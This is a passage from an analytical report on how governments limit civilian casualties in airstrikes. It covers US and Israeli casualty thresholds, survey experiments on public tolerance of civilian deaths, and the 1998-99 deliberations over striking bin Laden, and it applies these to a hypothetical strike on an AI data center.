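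The Pentagon stopped using numerical thresholds in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine, saying they were neither effective nor useful. The final comparison in the 2015 estimation procedure is therefore out of date. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, agreed that the threshold had served little purpose. He distrusted the estimates behind it, partly because planners had used old census figures. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought a threshold was still needed to force commanders to discuss what was acceptable. Her argument holds even if the estimates are poor, because someone senior can still use a rough figure to spot a dangerous strike.

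### Israel's limits in Gaza

Israel reportedly loosened its limits within hours of the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. An order issued at 1 p.m. that day allowed mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), an investigation in *The New York Times*. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could usually strike only if they expected no civilian casualties, according to *The Jerusalem Post*'s summary of the investigation. They could sometimes risk up to five and, rarely, ten. The new order also let officers attack militants who were at home with their families, not only those who were alone outside.

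The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped choose and vet targets. Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* adds that the Israeli military acknowledged the change but said its forces had consistently used lawful methods.

Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a note on how the newspaper used the group's data, reports that the limit of 20 applied even to relatively low-level Hamas members. Airwars also documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, though some of the dead may have been fighters, and the death tolls don't show what officers expected. Still, the reported limit for low-level targets is much higher than the US one. Gersten described a threshold of zero for a minor commander and 30 for bin Laden.

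A senior Israeli officer told the *Times* that military leaders had changed the rules because they believed Israel faced an existential threat. A government that believes this may value every target more highly, including ones it would previously have left alone.

### The near-certainty rule

In May 2013 President Barack Obama announced that the United States would carry out drone strikes outside declared war zones only if there was near certainty that they would cause no civilian casualties and that the target was the right person. The earlier standard was "reasonable certainty". The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

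Such a rule can block a strike that would pass a numerical threshold. Suppose a strike has a 10 percent chance of killing 20 civilians and a 90 percent chance of killing none. The expected number of deaths is 2, well below a threshold of 10, but 90 percent confidence that no civilians will die might not count as near certainty. Strikes to defend US forces in Somalia and Yemen sometimes followed a looser standard, however, according to Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes*.

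Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, estimated the rule's effect in Pakistan. They used strike records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organization, and took the midpoint between the lowest and highest reported deaths. Officials told them that the standard had come into use 18 to 30 months before Obama's speech, so they chose July 2011 as the starting date. Their totals before and after each date imply the figures in the middle column:

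| | Before July 2011 | July 2011 to May 2013 | After May 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 106 | 61 |
| Civilian deaths | 607 | 83 | 7 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

This comparison could reflect a decline that was already under way. The researchers therefore fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after July 2011 and measured the gap between them at that date. If nothing else changed abruptly at the time, the gap is the effect of the rule. They found about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month and 2 fewer per strike. The average share of the dead who were combatants also rose, from 69 percent in the first period to 95 percent in the second.

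The evidence for a sudden drop is weaker than those numbers suggest. The estimate of 12 comes from a window of 22 months on either side of the date, and it falls to between 8 and 10 with a window of 48 months. In the version of the test that allows most fully for uncertainty, a gap that large would appear about one time in seven even if the rule had no effect, and none of the main results meets the usual 5 percent threshold. The researchers also chose July 2011 partly because a statistical search found a break in the deaths around then, which makes the break look more certain than it is.

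Raman and colleagues also estimated that the rule had prevented 320 civilian deaths, by comparing the death tolls of later strikes with tolls drawn at random from strikes earlier in Obama's presidency. The figure is best read as an upper estimate because it assumes that the rule caused the whole improvement, some of which may have come from better technology, more patient operators, or changes in militants' behavior.

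Critics such as the civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer argued that the rule had made little difference. Modern War Institute's *How to avoid civilian casualties during drone strikes* replies that these critics dated the change from the speech and so missed that it came earlier. Even after 2011, the rule did not always protect civilians, and two operations in July 2012 killed a significant number of them.

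### Fewer strikes, or different ones

In Pakistan, strikes fell from an average of 5.2 a month before July 2011 to 3.2 afterwards, and civilian deaths fell from 11.9 a month to 1.7. If each strike had stayed as deadly as before, the drop in strikes would have reduced deaths only to about 7.3 a month. If only deaths per strike had fallen, there would have been about 2.8 deaths a month. On these figures, fewer strikes account for between a tenth and just under half of the fall in deaths.

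The rest came from fewer civilian deaths per strike. Under the new standard, officials had to identify a particular person instead of relying on behavior that looked like a militant's, and commanders gave the damage estimate more weight. Raman and colleagues found no abrupt drop in the number of strikes in July 2011, which also suggests that the rule mostly changed how US forces attacked. Bennett-Jones, using an earlier count from the same bureau, reports at most six civilian deaths in the first 42 strikes after Obama's speech.

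The rule probably prevented some strikes. A policy analyst told the researchers that it had caused "missed opportunities" to hit terrorists, but they found this hard to confirm. Strikes could also have declined because the United States had already killed the most dangerous militants in Pakistan. The records don't show how much each factor mattered, because they omit proposals that officials turned down.

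The researchers argue that the rule did not harm US security, because no attack on the American homeland came from Pakistan while it was in force. This is weak evidence, since such attacks are rare under any rule, but it does count against the claim that strict limits quickly lead to disaster.

Shortly after taking office in 2017, Donald Trump dropped this standard and returned to reasonable certainty. In 2021, Joe Biden imposed temporary limits close to Obama's and moved approval of strikes back to the White House. That August, a US drone strike in Kabul, apparently an exception to this arrangement, killed ten civilians and missed its intended target.

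### The civilian harm program and its dismantling

By then Congress had begun to write civilian protection into law. A 2018 act required the Pentagon to put a senior official in charge of policy on civilian casualties. In August 2022 the Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the fall of 2025. Congress then required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research, and in December 2023 the Pentagon issued a permanent instruction. Staff in the regional commands helped planners understand where civilians were, and some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes.

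The program was incomplete when the second Trump administration took office. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the program had mostly achieved seven of its 11 objectives and partly achieved the other four. Hiring problems and weak oversight had already caused delays.

The new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked commanders whether to cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small central office or close the program. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, the smallest offered, and two asked to keep everything, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), reported by ProPublica. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth cut much more than most of the commanders had chosen, reducing the staff from just under 200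 to about two dozen. Central Command had one person left out of 16 when the war with Iran began.

Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the center went from 40 people to nine during 2025. It also scrapped a database of civilian harm and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the school strike in Minab.

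Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and widened the categories of people and places that forces could attack. Her account relies on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel and gives no new numerical limit. If it is accurate, officers closer to the operation now make more of the decisions, and fewer specialists are there to question them.

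It is harder to establish how many deaths resulted. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Two strikes in Yemen caused most of those deaths. Central Command's warning about misidentification fits the reports of outdated intelligence in Minab. But nobody has shown that a full staff would have caught the error there, and some of the officials who say the program would have saved lives worked on it.

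In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the civilian protection program with 70 full-time staff. At the end of August the Pentagon was still exploring a partial restoration, according to WJCT's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026).

### How firm the limits are

A government can change most of these limits with an order. Israel changed its limits within a few hours, and Trump replaced Obama's drone standard soon after his inauguration. Laws are slower to change, but they did not prevent the US program's decline. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reported that the Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the requirement for the center. The requirement remained in law while the center lost most of its staff. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might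 be failing to comply with a policy that federal law requires, and Colby's office rejected a recommendation to draw up a compliance plan.

Commanders did more to keep the program going. One defense official told ProPublica that it would be "dead" without them. They supported it for moral reasons, but also argued that it made their strikes more accurate. Limits may therefore last longer when officers believe the limits help win wars, but that support is least useful when civilians are close enough to a valuable target to be hit with it.

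States have readily set the limits aside for such targets. In the hypothetical data center example, a threshold of 10 expected deaths would require approval from higher up the chain of command for a strike beside the town, with 40 expected deaths, while the local commander could approve a strike on the remote site, with 4. That difference could matter in a long war in which data centers were routine targets. But an attack meant to stop a rival's bid for dominance through AI would almost certainly need the head of government's approval, however few deaths planners expected.

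## What the public accepts: evidence from survey experiments

A head of government deciding whether to approve an attack may worry about how voters will react to civilian deaths. Researchers say the public shows "civilian casualty aversion" when support for a strike falls as the number of civilian deaths attributed to it rises. They can measure this aversion without knowing how much politicians follow public opinion. Most of their evidence comes from survey experiments in the United States and Britain.

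### How a survey experiment isolates the effect of deaths

Ordinary polls can't easily show how civilian deaths affect support for a war, because opposing a war may make people quicker to believe that it is killing civilians. Asking about deaths directly creates a different problem. In an earlier study by Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, approval of a hypothetical military action was 17 percentage points lower when the question mentioned 2,000 civilian deaths. Johns and Davies (2019), in *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action*, point out that such a question gives people with no firm view a reason to say no.

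In a survey experiment, researchers write versions of a short story about a possible strike that differ in one detail, such as the death toll, and randomly assign each respondent to read one. Suppose 1,000 people read that a strike will kill 100 civilians and another 1,000 read that it will kill 3,000. Because the assignment is random, both groups should contain about the same mix of hawks, pacifists, young people and old people. If average support is 3.2 in the first group and 3.0 in the second, the higher toll probably caused the difference, unless the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Respondents see only one version, so they are less likely to guess what the researchers are testing.

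### Four experiments in the United States and Britain

Johns and Davies surveyed 2,072 American adults and 2,628 British ones in 2010. In their first experiment, respondents read that their own government wanted to bomb factories in an unnamed country, which it accused of secretly developing nuclear weapons to use against its neighbors. Some respondents read a military expert's estimate that the strikes would kill 100 civilians, others read an estimate of 3,000, and the rest read no estimate. In the second experiment, the target was Iran's Bushehr nuclear facility and the estimate was 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 deaths. Respondents rated their support from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly support).

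| Target | Expected civilian deaths | Compared with | Change in US support | Change in British support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed country | 100 | No estimate | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| Unnamed country | 3,000 | No estimate | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| Bushehr | 500 | 50 deaths | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Bushehr | 5,000 | 50 deaths | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| Bushehr | 50,000 | 50 deaths | −0.36 | −0.52 |

The British change at 100 deaths could easily be due to chance, and the American one is only borderline significant. The other results are statistically significant but small. The researchers write that support "tended to slip rather than to plummet". An average fall of 0.36 could mean that 36 in every 100 people moved down by one point, or that 6 in every 100 went from strong support to strong opposition. The average does not distinguish between these cases, though the second would probably worry a politician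 more.

Other details of the stories mattered about as much. Support for bombing Bushehr rose by 0.17 points in the United States and 0.27 points in Britain when the strike would delay Iran's program by ten years instead of one. Americans were 0.39 points more willing to bomb a mainly Islamic country than a mainly Christian one. But neither the victims' religion nor whether they lived under a dictator changed how much support fell as the toll rose.

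Average support also varied little with how the victims were described. Some respondents read about "civilian casualties" and others about "ordinary Iranians" dying, and some British respondents read that many of the dead would be women and children.

The third experiment, conducted only in Britain, used a stronger treatment. Respondents read a mock newspaper report of a British air strike that had killed 10 or 100 civilians. Each report told the story of one victim, a man, a woman or a two-year-old boy, and most included a photograph. Respondents rated the strike 0.33 points less justifiable when it had killed 100 civilians rather than 10, but the higher toll had no clear effect on how uncomfortable they felt. They felt more uncomfortable when the victim was a woman than when it was a man, but judged the strike about equally justifiable.

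A leader who fears that photographs of dead children will reduce public approval may therefore be worrying about the wrong thing. Johns and Davies had expected the pictures and descriptions to matter more, and they acknowledge that other photographs might have had a larger effect.

The fourth experiment compared foreign civilians with British soldiers. Respondents read that Britain was considering sending troops to another country, either to end human rights abuses or to reopen blocked oil pipelines. The defence ministry's forecast was one of ten death tolls from 5 to 5,000, each roughly double the one before. Some respondents read that the dead would be British service personnel, and others that they would be civilians in the other country. In a straight-line fit, each step up the list lowered support by 0.09 points if the dead were soldiers and 0.05 if they were civilians. Going from 5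 deaths to 5,000 therefore lowered support by about 0.8 points for soldiers and 0.45 for civilians, although the evidence that the two slopes differ is only borderline.

Respondents did not object more to killing civilians when the purpose of the intervention was to protect them.

### Whether the first deaths matter most

The public does not seem to give every death equal weight, unlike the invented data center example, in which cutting expected deaths from 40 to 4 cut their total weight by 90 percent. In the Bushehr experiment, the first 450 additional deaths lowered American support by 0.24 points, the next 4,500 by only 0.03 and the next 45,000 by 0.09. The first drop was about 80 times as large per death as the second. The later changes in the United States are small enough that they could be due to chance, but in Britain support fell by another 0.23 points between 5,000 and 50,000 deaths,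 so people there were still responding to higher death tolls.

Each additional victim provokes less feeling as the total grows, an effect psychologists call psychic numbing. Very large tolls therefore restrain states less than they would if every life counted equally.

The lower end of the curve matters more for remote siting, and the results there are mixed. In the fourth experiment, support began to fall only when expected civilian deaths passed about 100. Johns and Davies suggest that people may sort tolls into three broad levels, which they call acceptably low, medium and unacceptably high. If so, 4 deaths and 40 could both count as acceptably low. Even the straight line through the same results implies a difference of only 0.15 points between 5 deaths and 50. In the newspaper experiment, however, people saw the strike as clearly less justified when it killed 100 civilians rather than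 10. Those deaths had already happened, and people may tolerate them less than forecast deaths.

An experiment by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh suggests that people may also react to whether any civilians die at all. He recruited 1,248 Americans online and asked them about planned strikes on terrorist training camps in Yemen. The basic version described a drone strike that would probably succeed without killing any civilians or Americans. Each of the other versions made one thing worse: the attack became a raid with about 25 US casualties, the drone strike was unlikely to succeed, or the drone strike would kill civilians. Support fell in all three cases, most when civilians would die and least when the strike was unlikely to succeed.

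Walsh cautions that his respondents were not a random sample of Americans. Johns and Davies add that he described the civilians in his story as innocent, which may have enlarged the effect, although describing them this way made no difference in their own British survey.

The effect of moving a data center away from a town on public restraint depends on which of these patterns is right. A strike might be expected to kill 40 people at the original site and four staff at a remote one. If voters ignore anything below about 100 deaths, public opinion gives the original site little protection, so the move would remove little. If voters object to any civilian death, the remote site would keep most of its protection. The move would make the largest difference if voters tolerated four deaths but not 40, or if a strike on the original site would kill several hundred people.

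### Moral and legal norms against winning the war

Scholars disagree about why people object to civilian deaths, and the reason affects when the objection will hold. Some think people apply moral or legal norms and believe that killing civilians is wrong. Others think people mainly want to win with few losses on their own side, in which case they would accept many civilian deaths from a strike expected to bring victory or save soldiers' lives.

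In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, Dill and Schubiger tested the two views on 3,000 Americans in 2017. Respondents first read that the United States had invaded an imaginary country called Esor. In one version, terrorists based there were about to attack the United States; in another, they posed no such threat; and a third left this information out. Respondents then chose between the options in five pairs of air attacks and five pairs of strategies for the whole war. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, researchers vary several features of each option at random and, with enough combinations, can estimate how much each feature matters on average.

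| What changed | Change in the chance that respondents chose the option (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Single attacks** | |
| About 2,000 civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −30.9 |
| Crucial instead of insignificant contribution to victory | +19.6 |
| Power plant serving a military base instead of a civilian member of the government | +10.1 |
| **Strategies for the war** | |
| 200,000 US military casualties instead of 200 | −32.5 |
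| 3 million enemy civilian casualties instead of 3,000 | about −20 |
| 80 percent chance of success instead of 40 percent | +12.9 |
| Cost of 36 percent of GDP a year instead of 1 percent | −7.8 |

These numbers look much larger than those of Johns and Davies, partly because respondents had to choose one of two attacks. A person who supports both, or neither, still has to pick one, and will often pick the one that kills fewer people. The results are therefore better evidence of which attack people prefer than of whether they want one. They suggest the public would press a government to disable a data center by the least deadly method, which is a form of restraint but wouldn't prevent the attack.

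For single attacks, the results favor the view that norms matter. Civilian deaths affected people's choices more than the attack's contribution to victory did, and people preferred military targets to civilian ones, as the law requires. Most could not have been consciously applying the law, because about 45 percent knew that laws of war existed but not what they required, and another 22 percent had never heard of them.

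But respondents did not follow the law in every respect. Dill and Schubiger found no clear sign that they weighed deaths against military advantage, as the rule against excessive harm requires. A toll of 2,000 deaths reduced support for a crucial attack about as much as for a trivial one. Similarly, Johns and Davies found that people were no more tolerant of deaths from a strike on Bushehr when it would set Iran back by ten years. If these results carry over to MAIM, a more important target would still win more support overall, but a government could not count on the importance of stopping a rival's AI project to make voters more tolerant of civilian deaths.

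The results for whole wars fit the other view better, because respondents gave more weight to American military casualties than to any others. Three million civilian casualties reduced support about as much as 20,000 US military casualties.

OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force* summarizes three experiments from 2014 that also support the view that people care most about their own side. In one, Americans chose between two ways of attacking a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory. Artillery would kill 200 Afghan villagers without endangering US troops, while a house-to-house assault would kill no villagers but some American soldiers would die. Respondents split almost evenly when 5 soldiers would die in the assault, but nearly three-quarters preferred artillery when 50 would die.

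In another scenario, respondents chose between two strikes on Taliban leaders. The small strike had a 45 percent chance of success and would kill 20 civilians, while the large one had a 90 percent chance and would kill 200. Support for the large strike was more than 20 percentage points lower when the Taliban leaders were unimportant than when they were important. Respondents thus weighed civilian deaths against military advantage, which Dill and Schubiger did not find. The results may differ because choosing between two strikes on one target makes the comparison easier. Even when military leaders said that success would have little effect on the war, 44 percent chose the large strike, which would kill 180 more civilians.

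The remaining experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the public applies the laws of war. Nearly two-thirds of respondents preferred a strike that would kill 500 villagers to a less effective one that would kill 20, even when US forces would deliberately target civilian homes to frighten other villages. They were also more willing to choose the deadlier strike if the villagers supported the Taliban. *Not Just a War Theory* gives a more favorable account of the American public. It reports that most people would risk some soldiers to spare a larger number of foreign civilians, but it too finds a heavy bias towards American troops.

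### Whose lives count, and for how much

The number of foreign civilian deaths that people treat as equivalent to the death of one of their own soldiers varies widely between studies. The even split over the laboratory implies a ratio of 40 Afghan civilians to one American soldier. In the wars in Dill and Schubiger's study, the ratio was about 150 to one. Johns and Davies's fitted lines imply that 5,000 civilian deaths reduced British support as much as 200 military deaths, a ratio of 25 to one. None of these ratios should be treated as fixed, because people respond so weakly to additional deaths at high tolls that the ratio depends on which tolls the researchers chose.

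All three rates still imply that people readily sacrifice foreign civilians to protect their own troops. A missile strike on a data center would put few troops at risk, so that reason for tolerating civilian deaths would be weaker. It could become stronger again if people expected the strike to prevent or start a war.

People's tolerance for civilian deaths also depends on the civilians' nationality. In *Weighing Lives in War*, Americans considering an attack on an important target in Afghanistan accepted foreign civilian deaths more readily than American ones, and Afghan deaths more readily than those of people from a neutral country such as India. Many valued compatriots much more highly even though they recognized that doing so was morally problematic. A state that attacked a foreign data center might therefore face more anger at home if some of the staff were its own citizens.

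In *Inconstant Care*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) found that nationalism and beliefs about whether soldiers agreed to the risk both help to explain who would shift danger from soldiers to foreign civilians. Israelis were more willing to do so than Americans or Britons.

Stephen Roblin offers a different explanation in a recent Cornell dissertation, which Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes. He argues that people judge wars by the moral instincts they apply to harm in ordinary life, not by legal rules they have absorbed. In six experiments, he found that support was highest when civilian deaths were accidental, lower when they were foreseeable and lowest when they were intentional. Concern for civilians weakened when the strike was effective, but it persisted.

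If Roblin is right, a published forecast could make the reaction worse, because an attacker that has estimated 40 deaths can't plausibly call them an accident, even if it did everything it could to reduce the number. The 2014 result on deliberately targeting homes suggests otherwise, since respondents did not mind the intent. But they were also choosing between a strike that would probably work and one that would probably fail.

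Explicit legal arguments have a modest effect. In research by Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace, reported by OpenGlobalRights, telling people that drone strikes violated international law lowered support by 6 to 8 percent. Over 40 percent still approved of the strikes, almost twice as many as opposed them.

### A nuclear attack on Iran

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested whether Americans would support killing civilians to save their own troops. In the scenario, as Preble (2017) describes it in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, Iran has started a war and killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can invade, which would kill another 20,000 Americans, or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city. Depending on the version, the bombing is a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians, or a conventional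 attack that would kill 100,000.

Sagan said that 60 percent of Americans approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost 60 percent when it would kill 2 million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). The difference was not statistically significant. Sagan called the approval of 2 million deaths the study's "most shocking finding" (Stanford News, 2017).

The higher toll did matter when the researchers asked people which option they preferred. People preferred the invasion to the attack that would kill 2 million, but not to either attack that would kill 100,000. Some who would have chosen the invasion were therefore willing to back the president if he chose the bomb. A leader who reads a poll of preferences before a strike may overestimate how much disapproval will follow.

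Respondents had motives besides saving soldiers. Some were offered a diplomatic deal in which Iran's supreme leader would lose political power but stay on as a spiritual figure, with immunity from prosecution. Of these respondents, 41.1 percent chose the deal and 40.3 percent still preferred to drop the bomb and kill 100,000 people. Preble sees a desire for revenge in this, and some of the written answers support his interpretation.

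He also doubts that Americans would be as willing to attack if the United States had struck first. This limits what the study can show about MAIM, where the attacker would strike first. Voters would have no dead soldiers to avenge, and they would have to believe a forecast about a technology.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) surveyed 2,957 Americans in the fall of 2024, before the actual war with Iran, using variations of the same story. The number of US troops who would die if the ground war continued ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version did not mention troop deaths. A nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Support for using the bomb rose with the number of American lives it would save, but even when 100 US troops were expected to die, there was significant support for the strike that would kill 2 million civilians. Support was lower when the story did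 not mention troop deaths.

People also gave extra weight to eliminating deaths. They supported a strike more when it reduced US losses from 8,000 to zero than when it reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 soldiers. This fits Walsh's evidence that people respond strongly to the difference between no deaths and some, but his result concerned foreign civilians.

Later in the survey, the researchers offered both nuclear strikes alongside the ground war. Some people who had opposed killing 100,000 civilians then accepted it as a lesser evil than the deadlier strike. A government could use the same effect to defend a much smaller attack. A strike on a data center that would kill 40 people will look more acceptable if officials first describe a plan that would have killed 400.

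### Deaths in an allied country

Civilian deaths can also affect an attacker by increasing foreign support for the country it has attacked. *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement* (Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin, 2024) examines this reaction among Americans, mostly regarding Ukraine. In one experiment, some respondents read that Russia's invasion had killed or injured more than 100,000 Ukrainian civilians, while others read a general account of the war. Support for US help to Ukraine was 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale among those who read about the casualties. In a nationally representative sample, the difference was 0.18 points.

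People also supported Ukraine more after reading about civilian casualties than after reading about the same number of military ones. The effects are about as large as many of those Johns and Davies found, but in the opposite direction. The deaths made people more willing to get involved in a war because somebody else had caused them.

In their last experiment, Kraitzman and colleagues asked 300 Americans about pairs of imaginary wars, each between a US ally and an adversary. Raising the ally's civilian casualties from zero to 100,000 made people about 40 percentage points more likely to support more aid. Raising the casualties in a single recent attack from zero to 200 separately added about 20 points, and damage to the ally's civilian infrastructure added about 10. Civilian casualties in the adversary country made no significant difference.

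If the effect of a single attack rose in proportion to casualties, an attack with 40 casualties in an allied country would add about 4 points of support for aid, and one with 4 casualties would add less than half a point. An attacker worried about bringing the United States into a war would therefore have less reason to avoid hitting a remote site. But the damage to the data center might still provoke a reaction, and governments have strategic reasons to help an ally that do not depend on public sympathy.

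The additional aid belongs mostly under retaliation (R) in the rule for the decision to strike, because it strengthens the attacked country. The aid could restrain even a government that doesn't answer to voters of its own.

### What happens when the deaths are real

Participants in these experiments learned the death toll from a story that gave them little reason to doubt it, whereas real voters often don't learn it at all. Johns and Davies counted stories in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 2003 to 2011 and found that the papers mentioned civilian deaths in Iraq at least 500 times a year. But reports often left out the number of dead or attributed it to a source that readers might distrust, such as Iraq's information minister. Because the number mattered most in the experiments, the researchers describe their results as the potential for casualty aversion rather than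 its actual effect on support for any particular war.

In the 1991 Gulf War, US aircraft bombed the Amiriyah bunker in Baghdad and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. One poll found that 92 percent of Americans had heard about it, yet support for the war did not fall. Americans may have accepted the claim that the bunker was also a military command post, or cared more that the war was going well.

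Support for the Iraq war did fall after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2004. Roblin attributes the fall to instinctive revulsion at cruelty to defenceless people. The contrast with Amiriyah fits his view that intent matters, since the abuse was plainly deliberate, but the two wars also differed in many ways. By 2004 the occupation was in trouble, so bad news may have reduced support more than it would have in the earlier war.

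In polls about airstrikes in general, support depends heavily on whether the question mentions civilian deaths. In 2015, 58 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they approved of drone strikes on extremists. In 2019, OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians* reported the results of a survey of 3,000 people. Almost two-thirds of the general public agreed that the United States should not use airstrikes if that meant killing innocent civilians, compared with only 26 percent of people who had voted for Donald Trump in the 2016 primaries. The 2019 question named no target and offered no alternative, so it probably overstates how many people would oppose a particular strike.

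The same survey found that military leaders influenced early Trump supporters the most. These supporters' opposition to such strikes rose by 12 percent when they read that military leaders opposed them, compared with 4 percent when human rights groups did and 5 percent when they read an appeal to international norms and treaties. A president with similar voters may have more to fear from a general's public objection than from the civilian deaths themselves.

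Governments can also delay or dispute the facts voters would need in order to react, as after the school strike in Minab. The death toll from a strike on a data center might be harder to dispute, because the operator would know who was on shift.

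## How leaders have weighed expected deaths

Researchers need records of real decisions, rather than surveys of voters, to tell whether leaders act on estimates of civilian deaths. Governments usually keep such records secret, but an unusually full set covers the several occasions in 1998 and 1999 when the United States considered attacking Osama bin Laden, the founder of al Qaeda. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, studied the documents and questioned officials from the president down.

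| Date and target | Expected civilian casualties | Other considerations | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1998, camps near Khowst, Afghanistan | Few, because the area was away from towns | Embassy bombings 13 days earlier; a gathering of al Qaeda leaders | Strike |
| August 1998, a tannery in Sudan | "Uninvolved people", no number given | Little damage to bin Laden | Dropped from the list |
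| December 1998, the governor's residence in Kandahar | About 100 to 300 | Doubtful intelligence; a mosque nearby | No strike |
| February 1999, a desert hunting camp | Lower risk than in a city | Visitors from the United Arab Emirates; doubtful intelligence | No strike |
| May 1999, in and around Kandahar | Some risk, no number given | Disagreement over the intelligence | No strike |
| June 1999, Tarnak Farms, an al Qaeda compound | 60 to 65 | "Slight impact" on bin Laden; blame if he retaliated | No strike |

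### A canceled raid and a quick decision to strike

In the spring of 1998 the CIA planned to have Afghan tribal fighters capture bin Laden. Its officers put the chance of success at about 30 percent. On May 29 the agency called off the raid, and the head of its bin Laden unit told officers in the field that cabinet-level officials thought the risk of civilian casualties was too high. He said the officials also worried about the fighters' safety and about the accusations that would follow if bin Laden died.

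Cabinet-level officials may never have made that decision. George Tenet, the CIA director, told the 9/11 Commission that he alone had stopped the raid, on the advice of his senior operations officers. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, said that nobody had presented the plan to the White House for a decision, though other officials remembered it differently. The CIA's senior managers did not think the plan would work. Concern for civilians may have contributed, but it was also a kinder explanation to give the disappointed officers than their managers' lack of confidence in the plan.

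On August 7 al Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The next day Tenet reported that bin Laden and several hundred others would soon gather near Khowst, in an area the CIA described as effectively a military base. President Bill Clinton's senior advisers quickly agreed to attack it with cruise missiles. The strikes killed 20 to 30 people in the camps but probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. Not having to argue about civilians at Khowst must have made agreement easier, but the embassy bombings had also given the government a much stronger motive than it had in May.

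The advisers also considered two targets in Sudan. One was a tannery they believed bin Laden owned, which Clinton took off the list because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people without seriously hurting bin Laden. The other was al Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum that the CIA suspected of making an ingredient for nerve gas. A White House intelligence official had initially warned that the plant's link to bin Laden was "rather uncertain". But Berger thought about what would happen if they spared the plant and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. Clinton approved the attack. No independent evidence has since emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

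The tannery is the clearest case in which concern for bystanders changed what the United States hit, but it had little value as a target. The attack on Al Shifa is closer to the situation imagined under MAIM. Officials attacked a civilian plant in a capital city on disputed technical evidence because the danger, if real, was enormous.

### Kandahar, December 1998

On December 20, 1998, the CIA learned that bin Laden would probably spend the night in part of the governor's residence in Kandahar. Ships in the Arabian Sea could fire cruise missiles within hours. Gary Schroen, a CIA officer in the field, urged his superiors to attack that night because they might not get another chance.

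Anthony Zinni, the general in charge of US forces in the region, predicted that the missiles would kill or wound well over 200 bystanders and might damage a nearby mosque. The senior intelligence officer on the Joint Staff predicted half as many casualties and did not expect damage to the mosque. Clinton's advisers decided against recommending the strike.

It is hard to separate the advisers' doubts about the intelligence from their concern about the harm a strike would do. A few weeks later Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote that the advisers had only half trusted the intelligence and had feared around 300 dead or injured. Tenet remembered doubts about the source and concern for the mosque. The head of the bin Laden unit recalled Tenet telling him that nobody had seen bin Laden for several hours, which persuaded everyone that the strike would probably fail.

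Weak intelligence and concern for civilians reinforced each other as reasons against a strike. The missiles would hit the bystanders whether or not bin Laden was there. If he was there half the time, and the missiles always killed him when he was, the United States would need two strikes on average for each success. At 300 casualties a strike, that is 600 casualties per success. Knowing for certain where he was would have halved that to 300. In the rule G > M + R + C, doubt about the target reduces the expected gain but not the term for civilian deaths.

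The head of the bin Laden unit thought the caution was misplaced. He complained at the time that the advisers feared offending Muslims if shrapnel hit the mosque, but had not shown the same concern when deciding to bomb Iraq, which the United States did that same week. His complaint suggests that officials cared about the political effect of the damage as well as the lives at risk. Later intelligence appeared to show that bin Laden had left his quarters before the missiles would have landed, so the strike would have killed bystanders and missed him.

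The 9/11 Commission concluded that fear of harming civilians was an important factor in the decision. That fear also led planners to consider the AC-130, a gunship that could fire much more precisely than a salvo of cruise missiles, and they drew up plans for its use. But the gunship could fly only a little over 2,000 miles without refueling, and the rescue aircraft it needed had an even shorter range, so it depended on bases and flight permission in the region. Nobody proposed the wider arrangement with Pakistan or another neighbor that this would have required, and the gunships never deployed.

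### A desert camp, a city and a compound

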